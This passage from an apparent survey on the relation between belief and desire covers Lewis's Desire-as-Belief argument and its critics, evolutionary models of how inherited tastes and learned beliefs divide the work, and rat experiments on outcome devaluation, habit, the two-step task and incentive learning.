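Stefánsson and Bradley reject Lewis's equation anyway, for a different reason. Suppose two friends, Ann and Bob, have fallen overboard and will drown without help. You are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, so by Desire-as-Belief your desire to save her is close to 1. But your desire to save both is about twice as strong, and a probability cannot exceed 1. For the equation to hold, you would have to be less than 50% sure that saving Ann would be good. With six friends in the water, your confidence could be no higher than one in six.

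Desire-as-Belief sets the zero of utility, which is otherwise arbitrary, at whatever is certainly not good. This makes it meaningful to call one thing "twice as desirable" as another. On that scale, saving both is twice as desirable as saving Ann if you would be indifferent between saving Ann for certain and an even chance of saving both or neither.

The trouble comes from treating goodness as all or nothing. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposed instead that a rational person desires a thing to the degree that she expects good from it:

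V(A) = Σ i × P(the world is good to degree i | A)

If each rescue makes the world better by 1, saving Ann is worth 1 and saving both people is worth 2, however sure you are that each rescue is good. This follows from Jeffrey's formula once the worlds have degrees of goodness. Broome thinks that followers of Hume and their opponents can both accept it, since the followers can say that people's desires determine how good a world is, and the opponents can deny this.

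Broome's equation seems to restore Invariance, because its weights are conditional on A and so do not change when the agent learns A. Stefánsson and Bradley avoid this by letting the meaning of "good to degree i" shift with the agent's state of mind, much as the meaning of "here" shifts with the speaker's location. If the phrase means "i units better than I expected", a world that was good to degree 3.5 yesterday may be good to degree 0 today, even though the world itself has not changed.

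Hájek and Pettit had used a similar idea to save Desire-as-Belief itself. If Å can be a different proposition for each state of mind, the equation can hold however the probabilities change. Lewis had foreseen this reply and wrote that "no anti-Humean should celebrate such an easy victory", since a proposition chosen to fit the agent's desires may have nothing to do with objective goodness. Hájek and Pettit answer that several serious theories of ethics make goodness depend partly on the agent's state of mind. Their answer is fair for those theories, but it doesn't help someone who thinks that what is good is the same for everyone.

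Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek proved a stronger version of Lewis's result in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997), but suggested that his opponents could avoid it by adopting a causal decision theory, which evaluates an act only by what it would bring about. Stefánsson and Bradley reply that the case of Ann and Bob refutes the simple equation under causal decision theory too.

In *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, Campbell (2017) reports that most critics have accepted the argument as sound and disputed only its importance. He grants Invariance and still thinks the argument fails. He argues that if Desire-as-Belief is true, the probability of Å must always equal the probability that something good happens given A. Evidence could then never destroy the independence of A and Å, and the voter could not have begun with the table above. Lewis could reply with his 1976 theorem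 that no proposition can have a probability that always matches a conditional probability in this way. Campbell points out that this would be a new argument against Desire-as-Belief, and that the theorem is controversial.

### Whether people who agree about everything can want different things

In Jeffrey's theory, almost every desire depends on belief, but any probabilities can be combined with any values for the possible worlds. Two rational people can therefore have exactly the same beliefs, including beliefs about what is good, and still want different things.

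People who think evaluative beliefs fix desires reject free combination. In the strongest version of their view, a rational person's desire for A equals her probability that something objectively good happens given A, so two rational people with the same beliefs must have the same desires. Campbell observes that Lewis never tried to refute this version. It still allows any opinion about the weather to go with any desire, as long as the person's beliefs about what is good fit that desire. It also leaves open whether belief and desire have separate mechanisms, since rationality could require two states to match even if the brain stores them in different places.

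Hájek and Pettit note that different pairs of a probability function P and a value function V can fit a person's preferences equally well, and that Desire-as-Belief can hold for one pair and fail for another. Her preferences are then not enough to determine whether her desires match her beliefs about the good.

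## What natural selection does to knowledge and values, 1974 onward

When Jeffrey's swimmer learns that a lifeguard is on duty, her desire to swim grows stronger, but the value she places on drowning stays the same. She did not acquire her horror of drowning by weighing evidence. People who feared deep water probably left more descendants than people who didn't care whether they drowned, and the same process of natural selection shaped the eyes and brain she uses to form beliefs about lifeguards.

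### Checks that act before death does

The American psychologist Donald T. Campbell (not the Campbell who criticised Lewis) spent much of his career studying how selection could produce knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology*, he coined the term "evolutionary epistemology" in 1974. He held that every improvement in an organism's fit to its surroundings begins with blind variation. Organisms or their actions vary without foresight, the surroundings favour some variants, and some mechanism preserves them.

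Under natural selection, the failures die. Campbell called a process "vicarious" if it substitutes for natural selection by sorting actions inside the organism, before any of them can kill it. In his last paper, published after his death in *Evolution and Cognition* (1997), he reserves the word "knowledge" for these processes, which include vision, trial-and-error learning and a blind person's exploration of a room with a cane. In 1960 he had counted any adaptive form as knowledge, so even a whale's streamlined body might have qualified.

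A bitter taste is a simple vicarious selector. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) gives the example of an animal that avoids the risk of poison by spitting out a bitter berry. Suppose each bitter berry supplies 1 unit of nourishment, but one in twenty is also poisonous and does 100 units of harm. Eating one is worth 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4 on average. An animal born with a dislike of bitterness that outweighs the nourishment will act as if it had made this calculation.

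The dislike is a valuation, because it makes the animal reject the berry. It also works as a prediction, because it is useful only as long as bitterness goes with poison. But the animal has no separate record of how common the poison is or how much harm it does. If one berry in a hundred were poisonous and the poison did 500 units of harm, the average would again be −4, and selection would favour the same dislike. If the animal's descendants reached an island where bitter berries were harmless, they would have no estimate of the danger to revise. They would keep spitting out good food until experience or further selection weakened the dislike.

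This is awkward for Hume's claim that passions represent nothing and so cannot be false. The animal's dislike of the taste exists because of a correlation between taste and poison, and that correlation can fail, much as a belief can. A follower of Hume can still rightly reply that the feeling itself contains no error, since the animal really does dislike the taste, whatever is in the berry.

*The Organization of Knowledge* (2022) argues that Campbell doesn't explain what makes one process a stand-in for another. The paper proposes that a process is a stand-in because of how it regulates the organism's behaviour and internal state. The taste would qualify, since it controls whether the animal swallows.

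The simplest case may be bacterial chemotaxis, the movement of bacteria towards some chemicals and away from others. A bacterium such as *Escherichia coli* swims in fairly straight runs and tumbles now and then, which points it in a random new direction. If the concentration of food has been rising, it tumbles less often and so keeps going. If the concentration has been falling, it tumbles more often. The same internal signal registers that conditions are getting worse and makes the bacterium tumble. A modeller could describe the bacterium with probabilities and utilities, but it has no state that records only where the food is or only how much it needs food.

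Prediction and valuation begin to separate when an organism has several layers of selectors. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn. An animal that can also recognise a thorn bush and anticipate the pain can avoid the bush without touching it. Pain still supplies the value, while sight and memory supply the forecast. The animal could learn that a certain bush has no thorns and walk through it, while still disliking pain as much as before.

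### Why selection attached utility to food

If selection rewards only descendants, a rational creature could in principle want only descendants and eat just because eating helps to produce them. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, ask why people like food for its own sake. They answer that an animal has only part of the information that bears on what it should do. Only the animal can see where food is today, but it could not easily discover by experiment that food improves survival, as it has over countless generations.

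In Rayo and Robson's model, an animal chooses an action x, and its fitness depends on x and on an unknown state σ. The ancestral record, s, carries some information about σ, and the animal's own observation, t, adds some. They treat evolution as if it were an employer choosing an employee's goals, which is shorthand for the outcome of long trial and error. The inherited utility function can reflect s but cannot vary with t. The animal doesn't know s, and it maximises expected utility given t.

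They set aside two other designs. Animals could be born knowing everything in the ancestral record, and then safely care only about offspring. But people are not born knowing that a mate with a compatible immune system is good for their children. Such mates apparently just smell good to them. Alternatively, utility could vary with every detail the animal observes, so that the best act in each circumstance had a utility of 1 and every other act 0. That animal would need no beliefs, but it would have to inherit an immense list of circumstances and responses.

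The following case uses their simplest example, with invented numbers. An animal has to decide how much fat, x, to store for the winter. The ideal amount is σ, and the animal's fitness is −(x − σ)², so storing too little or too much lowers its fitness. Past winters suggest that it will need 10 units, but the animal has seen only a mild autumn, which suggests 6. If both sources are equally reliable, the best estimate is 8. An animal that wanted only offspring would store 6, because the autumn is its only evidence, and its expected fitness would be (8 − 6)² = 4 lower than if it stored 8.

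Selection can remove this loss without changing what the animal believes, by adding a taste for being fat:

U = −(x − σ)² − w × (x − 10)²

The first term is fitness. The second penalises any departure from 10 units, and w is the strength of the penalty. Rayo and Robson show that the best w is λ / (1 − λ), where λ is the ancestral record's share of the two sources' total reliability, and a source's reliability is one divided by its variance. With equal reliability, λ is 0.5 and w is 1. The animal still expects to need 6 units, but it now maximises −(x − 6)² − (x − 10)² and stores 8.

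| Share of reliability in the ancestral record (λ) | Strength of the taste (w) | Fat the animal stores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 8 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 9 |

As λ approaches 1, the taste overwhelms the animal's own judgement and it stores 10 units whatever the autumn was like.

The general theorem gives conditions under which the best utility function is fitness plus a separate extra term for each kind of action. The main ones are that higher s and higher t both indicate a higher σ, that a higher σ makes more of every action worthwhile, and that doing more of one action never makes another less worthwhile. Caring only about offspring is then almost never the best design, because an animal that does so acts on t alone, and for any given t its choice can be right for at most one value of s.

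Rayo and Robson illustrate the result with a hiker crossing Baffin Island. Rivers are the greater danger overall because there are so many of them, but the hiker worries more about polar bears. A hiker seldom has a good reason to approach a large animal with fangs, so a strong inherited fear of one does little harm. Crossing a river is often worthwhile, and the hiker's own view of the current is a better guide than any instinct. The story is plausible, but it is only an anecdote, and Rayo and Robson do not test it.

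The fat-storing animal believes it will need 6 units, but its taste leads it to store 8. Another animal might care only about offspring and have inherited the ancestral information as a belief, so that it expects to need 8. The two would store the same amount after any autumn, so beliefs and utilities cannot be identified from their behavior alone. Selection acts on what animals do, so it would not favor either one unless one kind of brain took fewer resources to build or was easier for mutation to produce.

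### Tastes that correct mistakes

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, start with an animal that misjudges its evidence, unlike Rayo and Robson's, which reasons perfectly from what it has seen. The animal can accept or reject an option, such as an opportunity to eat. It survives to reproduce with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects. It receives a rough signal about each probability and has to use the same rule to turn every signal into an estimate, even though some signals are much more accurate than others.

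They defend this restriction by comparing two ways selection could improve the animal's choices. Mutations can easily make some individuals like carrots a little more than others, and selection then preserves whichever taste works best. Building in an understanding of vitamin A and its effects on the body would take a much longer search. An individual can't learn the missing knowledge from experience, because many years of plenty are weak evidence that there will be no famine next year.

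Let δ be the animal's estimate of p − q. If surviving to reproduce has a utility of 1 and the act of eating has an extra utility of y, the animal eats when y + δ is above 0. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the best y satisfies

E(p − q | δ = −y) = 0

This means the animal should be undecided exactly when eating and not eating are, on average, equally good for it given its signals. If its estimates are right in those borderline cases, y should be 0.

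In one of their examples, p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the animal perceives it exactly. The value of q is always 1/3, but the animal's impression of q is pure noise, also spread evenly from 0 to 1. The average true difference given δ is 1/6 + δ/2, which is zero when δ = −1/3, so y = 1/3. The animal succeeds half the time without any taste for food and about 52.5% of the time with it. An animal that knew q would succeed about 55.6% of the time, so the taste makes up a little under half of the success lost to bad information.

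The size of the taste depends on both how valuable food is and how closely the animal's estimates follow reality. If the average true difference given δ is a + bδ, where b measures that closeness, the best y is a / b. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, y is 0.2. If b falls to 0.1, y rises to 1, and since δ can't be lower than −1, hardly any belief could then stop the animal from eating. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why nobody can go without blinking for long. People can partly control their blinking but are unlikely ever to have good evidence that they should stop.

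They then consider an animal whose judgement is better in one setting than in another. A hunter may know a lot about the dangers of today's hunt but little about the chance of famine. Suppose the best extra utility for eating a steak is 0.1 when he would have to hunt for it and 0.4 when it is in front of him. A single fixed utility for eating steak cannot equal both. But if eating steak has a utility of 0.1 and leaving a visible steak uneaten has a utility of −0.3, the difference between eating and not eating is 0.1 when he would have to hunt and 0.4 when the steak is in front of him.

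This would explain why people put a bowl of cashews away before dinner. They would most like the nuts to be out of sight, would next prefer to eat them, and would least like to look at them without eating. The usual theory cannot represent this ranking if the only outcomes are eating and not eating, because the utility of not eating depends on what else was available. It can if "not eating while looking at cashews" counts as a separate outcome, as in Savage's treatment of the picnic. Either way, the presence of the nuts changes what people want because, in the past, it indicated how far they could trust their own beliefs. Utilities here are adapted to how reliable beliefs are, so the two are more closely connected than they would be if they only shared an origin.

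### Whether evolved desires follow fitness

Korb and Brumley (2015), in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, accept that utilities correct for the gap between what animals predict and what is good for them. But they object to the conclusion, which they attribute to the economists, that how much an animal likes an act is therefore unrelated to how much the act contributes to fitness. This would follow only if prediction errors were random. If animals tend to underestimate how good the best acts are and how bad the worst ones are, the corrections will make them like the good acts and dislike the bad ones.

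The logical point is sound, but it is doubtful that it applies, at least to Samuelson and Swinkels, who write that valuable choices will tend to have large utilities. In the formula a / b, a larger a means both a more valuable option and a stronger taste.

Korb and Brumley also ran simulations on a 41-by-41 grid, starting with 40 agents. Each agent had a utility for one of two acts and a prediction of how often each act would lead to offspring. It chose by the rule that Samuelson and Swinkels use, and its offspring inherited its numbers with small mutations. With predictions held fixed, the correlation between utility and fitness was about 0.012 in one environment and −0.0125 in another. Both figures are statistically distinguishable from zero but tiny. The prediction errors did not change which act looked better in either environment, so utilities had little to correct.

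The second experiment varied which trait evolved first. The agents began by underestimating one of the acts. When utilities could evolve from the start and predictions only after 150 time steps, the average utility of that act reached 0.838. In the reverse order it reached 0.402. Utilities had longer to evolve in the first case, which explains part of the difference. But they had just as long when both traits evolved from the start, and the average then reached only 0.630, so the order seems to matter. An agent that already likes the right act or predicts well has less to gain from the other trait. However, apart from the effect of crowding, the probabilities of success were the same for every agent throughout a run. Any utility strong enough to produce the right choice was therefore as good as any other, so the exact sizes mean little.

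All of these models suggest why selection might produce separate beliefs and utilities. Regularities that last for many generations, such as the value of food, can shape inherited tastes. An animal has to learn facts that change within its lifetime, such as where the food is, through its senses. An animal with both inherited tastes and learned beliefs can revise its beliefs about where food is every day while its liking for food stays the same.

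### Animals with less than two kinds of state

The economists assume from the start that the animal forms estimates and weighs them against its tastes, but many organisms probably do neither. The philosopher Ruth Millikan argued in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995) that the most basic representations, which she named after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories, describe the world and direct behavior at the same time. For example, a honeybee's dance indicates where there is nectar and also sends other bees there. The bees don't need a separate desire for nectar to act on this information. The bitter taste and the bacterium's signal also both describe and direct.

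In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), Kim Sterelny described when animals would need more than a single cue tied to a single response. Spurrett summarises the argument in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*. A cockroach has hair cells that respond to gusts of air and set it running, which works because enough of the gusts come from predators. Such simple systems fail where the same cue can mean different things, or where other organisms produce misleading cues. An animal then does better if it combines several cues, which Sterelny calls robust tracking. It may also do better with more than one possible response to the same situation, which he calls response breadth.

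When an animal has both, it can have a "decoupled representation", a lasting record that draws on many cues and is not tied to any one act. An animal with a record that a leopard sleeps in a certain tree might choose another path, keep its young away or feed nearby while the leopard is out hunting, depending on what it needs at the time. Sterelny calls such states belief-like, and they are the nearest thing in this literature to the beliefs of decision theory, because they stay the same while the animal's aims change.

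Spurrett observes that philosophers who write about the evolution of minds have said more about beliefs than about what he calls preferences, states that rank the actions available in a situation. He argues that preferences could have evolved first. A creature with preferences but no beliefs could do quite well, whereas it would gain nothing from beliefs alone, because nothing would turn them into action.

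His main evidence is a class of computer programs that use model-free reinforcement learning. Such a program stores a value for each action in each situation and corrects it after every reward. For the animal with the two feeding grounds, the rule might be

new value = old value + 0.1 × (food received − old value)

If the stored value of patch A is 5 and the animal finds 10 units there, the value rises to 5.5. If the animal finds nothing next time, the value falls to 4.95. More elaborate versions of this rule pass value back to earlier actions in a sequence. Programs that learn this way can come to choose well without representing what an action leads to.

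Spurrett admits that these programs often get help that animals don't. A program that learns chess receives the exact position of every piece and never has to tell a bishop from a pawn by sight. So he adds an argument from anatomy. A dog uses the same leg to walk and to scratch, and cannot do both at once. Any animal whose limbs have several uses needs a way to choose between them. It could use fixed priorities, but it would do better to compare how much each action is worth at the moment. Preferences are therefore useful even to an animal that has no model of the world.

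Fixed priorities are sometimes enough. Giant sea slugs eat almost any animal matter they come across, including the eggs of other sea slugs, but they don't eat their own eggs while laying them. During laying they release a hormone that stops the mouth from moving, so they don't need a belief about whose eggs these are or a preference for sparing them.

One objection is that an animal can't rank actions by situation unless it can tell situations apart, and that telling them apart is already a simple form of belief. Spurrett replies that a belief has to be available when its cue is absent and usable for more than one purpose. These requirements seem reasonable, since without them the cockroach's response to a gust would count as a belief too.

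It is less clear that what remains is a desire. Spurrett's preferences represent the expected utilities of actions, so each one, like the stored value of patch A, already combines a probability with a utility. His argument therefore shows that an animal can store the product of belief and utility before it can store either factor separately. This matters for the order of evolution, but it doesn't show that utilities in the decision theorist's sense came before beliefs. Spurrett claims only to have described a way it could have happened.

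He also considers that the two may have evolved together out of states like Millikan's. He points out that an animal with many such states will often have two that require the same limbs, one to approach something and another to sit and scratch, and would benefit from a way to compare them. Spurrett thinks the comparison requires a common currency, while Heylighen holds that an organism's many selectors never combine into a single scale of value.

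### Whether perception shows the world or its payoffs

Decoupled representations are useful only if they are reasonably accurate, and selection does not favor accuracy as such. Campbell, citing the German sociologist Georg Simmel, conceded that "true" and "useful" become hard to tell apart on an evolutionary account. He compared beliefs to the bodies of sharks and killer whales. Hydrodynamics shaped both animals, but so did the advantages of speed to a predator and their different ancestries. Similarly, the facts are only one of the influences on which beliefs survive selection.

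The American cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues went further and argued that selection generally favours perception of payoffs over perception of facts. In *Natural selection and veridical perceptions*, Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010) set up evolutionary games between strategies based on perceiving how much of a resource there is and strategies based on perceiving only how useful that amount would be. Using exact solutions and random simulations of very large populations, they found that the accurate strategies could die out.

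In an invented example, an animal drinks at pools of four depths. Shallow pools are foul and deep ones hide crocodiles, so the pools in between are best for drinking. The animal also needs places to wade across, where the water must be less than 50 cm deep.

| Depth of pool | Value for drinking | Value for wading |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 1 | 9 |
| 40 cm | 9 | 9 |
| 60 cm | 9 | 1 |
| 90 cm | 1 | 1 |

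Suppose first that the animal is choosing a pool to drink from, and its eyes can distinguish only two colours. If pools under 50 cm look pale and deeper ones look dark, each colour covers one good pool and one bad one, so the animal averages 5 whichever colour it prefers. If instead the two good pools look green and the two bad ones red, it can always choose green and get 9. An animal with the second kind of vision will outbreed one with the first, even though it cannot tell a puddle from a deep pool.

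Hoffman, Singh and Prakash (2015), in *The Interface Theory of Perception*, compare perception to the icons on a computer screen, which are useful because they hide how the computer works. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021), by Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, supports this view with a theorem about payoffs chosen at random from all the possibilities. The advantage of perceiving payoffs over perceiving the truth increases with the number of different percepts the animal can have. Whether the theorem applies to real animals depends partly on how closely their payoffs resemble random ones. If more of something is always better, for example, a sense that ranks amounts by payoff also ranks them by size.

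If Hoffman is right, the separation of beliefs and utilities runs into trouble earlier than decision theory assumes, because the states that should give an animal facts would already be valuations. But the animal with green and red pools can't use those colours to find a place to wade across, because one green pool is 40 cm deep and the other 60 cm, and the red pools are just as mixed.

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) make this point in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*. Earlier simulations had given each perceiver a single payoff function. But a person may want a stick as firewood one moment and as a weapon the next, and the stick looks the same to her both times. In their simulations, as the number of independent goals increased, the difference between the fittest perceptual systems and accurate ones disappeared. The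 pools show how this can happen. To drink, the animal must tell the middle depths from the extremes, and to wade, it must tell the two shallower pools from the two deeper ones. Eyes that fully serve both purposes need four colours, one for each depth, and so carry as much information as a depth gauge.

The philosopher Manolo Martínez argued in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* (2019) that Hoffman's case works only for agents like Sterelny's cockroach, which respond to single cues. An animal that has to combine several pieces of information to find out what is useful may have to work out the facts first.

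These replies show that selection can produce states that are neutral between an animal's goals, even though it favours only success in achieving them, provided that perception stays fixed while the goals vary. An animal with one goal, or one whose senses changed with each goal, would have no such need for accuracy. The replies do not show that perception resembles the world, since the four colours could come in any order and an animal might never perceive features that matter to none of its goals.

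### What a shared origin implies

Knowledge and values did not evolve independently, so the claim that they change independently is false if it is meant as a claim about evolutionary history. Inherited tastes make up for what animals don't know and for the mistakes they tend to make, and the variety of an animal's goals affects how accurate its perception needs to be.

Beliefs and utilities that evolved together can still be stored separately in an adult animal. A cow's grinding teeth and long gut evolved together because each is more useful with the other, but they are separate organs, and breaking a tooth doesn't change the gut. Similarly, selection fitted the fat-storing animal's taste for 10 units to the gaps in its knowledge. But if the animal sees signs of a hard winter and comes to expect that it will need 8 units instead of 6, it stores 9 instead of 8, and its taste is still for 10.

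Free combination also survives, because it concerns rationality, not fitness. Suppose a mutant inherits both the taste for 10 units and a belief containing the ancestral information that the taste evolved to replace. It expects to need 8 units but stores 9, and gets too fat, because the past winters affect how much it stores through both the taste and the belief. Such animals would be rare, but their beliefs and desires would be consistent.

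A single state serves as both belief and utility in the examples of the bitter taste, the bacterium and the stored value of a feeding ground. Evolutionary theory allows for animals with this design, animals with separate beliefs and utilities, and animals that use one design for some choices and the other for the rest. Only experiments can show which design a particular animal has.

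## What experiments on animals and brains found, 1981 onward

A rat that keeps its beliefs apart from its utilities and a rat that stores only learned values may press a lever for food equally often. They should behave differently if the food loses its appeal while the lever is unavailable. When the lever returns, the first rat can work out that it is no longer worth pressing, but the second has to press it to find out.

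### Spoiling the food

Adams and Dickinson (1981) ran this test in Cambridge and reported it in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. Then, without letting the rats press, they made one group ill after it ate the food it had worked for, so that it learned to dislike that food. A control group learned to dislike the free food instead. Psychologists call this procedure outcome devaluation.

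When the rats could press the lever again, it delivered nothing. The rats that disliked the food they had worked for pressed less than the control rats, which disliked the free food. Because no food arrived, the rats could not have learned during the test that pressing now led to food they disliked. Sickness alone doesn't explain the difference, because the control rats had been ill too, and later tests confirmed that their aversion was about as strong. The result was the same in both experiments, one in which the rats received the two foods on separate days and one in which the foods alternated within each session.

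To press less, a rat has to combine two things it learned on separate occasions: that the lever produces this food, and that this food is now unpleasant. The drop in pressing is therefore good evidence for separate mechanisms. It also supports half of the claim that beliefs and utilities can change independently, since the rat came to want the food less without losing its record of where the food came from. It doesn't show that the rat has anything as precise as a probability, because a simple link between lever and food would be enough to explain the result.

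### Why a learned value cannot be taken apart

The animal that updated one stored value for each feeding ground was a model-free learner. A model-based learner instead works out the value of an act from a record of what the act leads to and how good that is. When an act is one step in a sequence, the model-free rule needs a term for what comes next:

Q_new = Q_old + α × (r + V_next − Q_old)

Here Q is the learned value of an act, r is the immediate reward, V_next is the learned value of the situation the act leads to, and α sets how fast the learner adjusts (it was 0.1 for the feeding grounds). Many versions also reduce V_next to allow for delay.

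Suppose a lever delivers a pellet on half of all presses, a pellet has a utility of 10, and nothing else of value follows. The learned value of pressing settles at around 5. Other combinations of probability and utility would give the same value. The table also gives the value pressing should have once the pellets cause nausea and their utility drops to −10.

| Chance of a pellet | Old utility of a pellet | Learned value of pressing | Correct value after the change |
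|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | −10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | −5 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 5 | −1 |

A rat that has stored only the 5 cannot tell which row it is in. It has no record that the lever produces pellets, so learning that pellets are nasty gives it no reason to change the 5.

In Adams and Dickinson's test, with α at 0.1, a press that produced nothing would lower a model-free rat's learned value from 5 to 4.5, whether or not the pellets had been spoiled. A model-free rat that disliked the pellets would therefore press as often as one that liked them. The real rats pressed less if they disliked the pellets, so something other than a learned value controlled at least part of their pressing. If a press did produce a spoiled pellet, the learned value would instead fall from 5 to 5 + 0.1 × (−10 − 5) = 3.5, and after enough of these pellets the model-free rat would stop pressing.

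### Rats that keep pressing

Adams reported in 1982 that more training could remove the effect of devaluation. Some rats earned food with 100 lever presses and others with 500 before he spoiled the food for them. In a later test without food, the rats trained with 100 presses pressed less than rats that still liked the food, but those trained with 500 pressed just as much, as a model-free learner would. Dickinson regarded this as habit, in which the sight of the lever triggers the press and the food plays no part in the decision. A pure habit may not include a learned value, only a strong link between the lever and the movement. In either case, the rat presses from a single learned tendency that doesn't keep its knowledge separate from its values.

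In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats learned to press different levers in response to different signals. After the experimenters made the food pellets nauseating, the rats still pressed the lever that matched each signal, as much as control rats did. Once pellets arrived again, they pressed less than the controls. So the rats disliked the pellets and still knew which lever went with which signal, but their dislike did not affect their pressing until they met the pellets again.

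Long training does not always produce habits. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla found in 1985 that rats remained sensitive to devaluation after extensive training. In people, one experiment in 2009 produced habits by overtraining, but in 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to do so.

*Habits as action sequences* (Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine, 2014) explains the persistent pressing without learned values. With practice, a rat may come to select and evaluate a whole sequence, such as pressing the lever and going to the food tray, as a single act, and so overlook a change in the value of something along the way. The paper also reports that overtrained rats became sensitive to devaluation again after a long period without food from the lever. This suggests that the rats still knew what the lever produced but had stopped using that knowledge. If so, overtraining changes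 how a rat selects its actions, and persistent pressing is weak evidence that belief and utility have fused in memory.

### The two-step task

Many researchers use the two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011, to look for the same distinction in people. The participant first chooses between two symbols, X and Y, which lead to two situations, here called rooms. X leads to room 1 with probability 0.7 and to room 2 with probability 0.3, and Y does the reverse. In each room the participant makes a second choice, which may win money. The chances of winning drift slowly, so the participant always has something to learn.

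Suppose a participant thinks she has a 0.5 chance of winning in either room. She chooses X, ends up in room 2, the less likely room after X, and wins. If she is a model-free learner with α = 0.2, she raises the learned value of X to 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6 and chooses X again. If she is model-based, she raises the value of room 2 to 0.6 instead. X is then worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 and Y is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57, so she switches to Y.

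Daw and colleagues found a mixture of the two patterns in people's choices. Other researchers then used the balance between them to measure how much a person relies on habit, but later work casts doubt on that measure. Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan showed in 2015 that a learner without a model of the task can produce the model-based pattern if it keeps track of which room has recently given rewards. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare argued in 2020 that the opposite mistake is also possible, because participants who misunderstand the task may plan with a wrong model and so look model-free. When they gave participants fuller instructions, the choices were almost entirely model-based.

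The task tests whether people use their beliefs about what leads to what. Even a perfect version would reveal little about their utilities, because a win is worth the same amount of money throughout. A better test of whether beliefs and utilities are separate is to change what the animal wants.

### Hunger, thirst and the need to taste again

Food's value to an animal can be changed by making the food nauseating or, more ordinarily, by changing how much the animal needs it. In the example of the animal leaving its den, the modeller moved the reward from the berries to the spring when the animal became thirsty. Rats often do not adjust so easily. Dickinson and Balleine (1994), in *Motivational control of goal-directed action*, concluded that an animal pressing a lever for food has to learn how good the food is in a given bodily state by eating it in that state. They call this incentive learning.

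Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, describe an earlier experiment by Balleine on hunger. He trained hungry rats to press for pellets, let some of them eat their fill, and then tested all of them without pellets. The full rats pressed as much as the hungry ones, unless they had eaten the pellets on an earlier occasion when they were not hungry.

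Lopez and his co-authors repeated the design with thirst, in two experiments with 16 rats each. Before training, half the rats tasted a flavoured drink while thirsty, and the other half after drinking their fill of water. All the rats then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for the drink. Finally, the experimenters let half of each group drink as much water as they wanted and tested every rat with a lever that delivered nothing.

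| State when the rats first tasted the drink | State at the test | Presses, as a share of the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |
| Full of water | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Full of water | 107% |
| Full of water | Full of water | 40% |

Only the last group differed reliably from the others. The rats in the third group were not thirsty, but they pressed the lever at least as much as the thirsty rats. When the lever began to deliver the drink again, the rats that were not thirsty pressed less, relative to their training, than the thirsty ones, which showed that the drink was less attractive to them.

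In a further experiment, 36 rats learned to earn one drink by pressing a lever and another by pulling a chain. They had first tasted one drink while thirsty and the other while full of water. When the experimenters tested them full of water, the rats reduced the action that had earned the drink they had tasted in that state. If being full had merely made them sluggish, they would have reduced both actions equally. The drink's lower value therefore affected their behaviour through their knowledge of which action earned it.

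These results complicate the claim that beliefs and utilities change independently. The rats' need for the drink fell, but the value that controlled their lever pressing did not. They had to learn the new value from experience, just as they had learned what the lever did. One could say the rat's utility attaches to how pleasant the drink is, and its stored "value" is a belief about how pleasant the drink will be. Hume's man who stops wanting a fruit once he is convinced it isn't delicious fits the same description. On this reading, beliefs and utilities still change independently, but the value stored for the drink is not a pure utility because it contains a belief about the rat's own reactions.

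The same sometimes seems to apply to illness. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reviews experiments in which rats pressed a lever for sugar water and then became ill once. When tested later, they pressed less only if they had since tasted the sugar water again and found it disgusting. But Rescorla found in the early 1990s that after one bout of illness, rats reduced the action that had earned the food without tasting the food again, so incentive learning is not always necessary.

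### The rats that suddenly wanted salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, found a change of value that needed no tasting. Whenever one metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, a tube squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the mouth of each of their 12 rats. The rats could not prevent this, and pressing the lever did nothing. They learned to turn away from the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. A second lever signalled sugar water, which they liked, and a third signalled nothing.

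After at least 50 pairings of the lever with the salt, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that create a strong appetite for salt. None of the rats had ever been short of salt. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without any liquid. The rats went straight to the salt lever the first time it appeared. They sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the third lever.

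A learned value cannot explain this, since all the rats' earlier experiences with the salt lever had been bad. Later in the same session they tasted the salty water and mostly liked it. Several days after that, when their bodies had enough salt again, the lever lost much of its attraction, even though the last salty water it had signalled had tasted pleasant. Both times, the rats' wanting matched their bodily need and went against their most recent experience.

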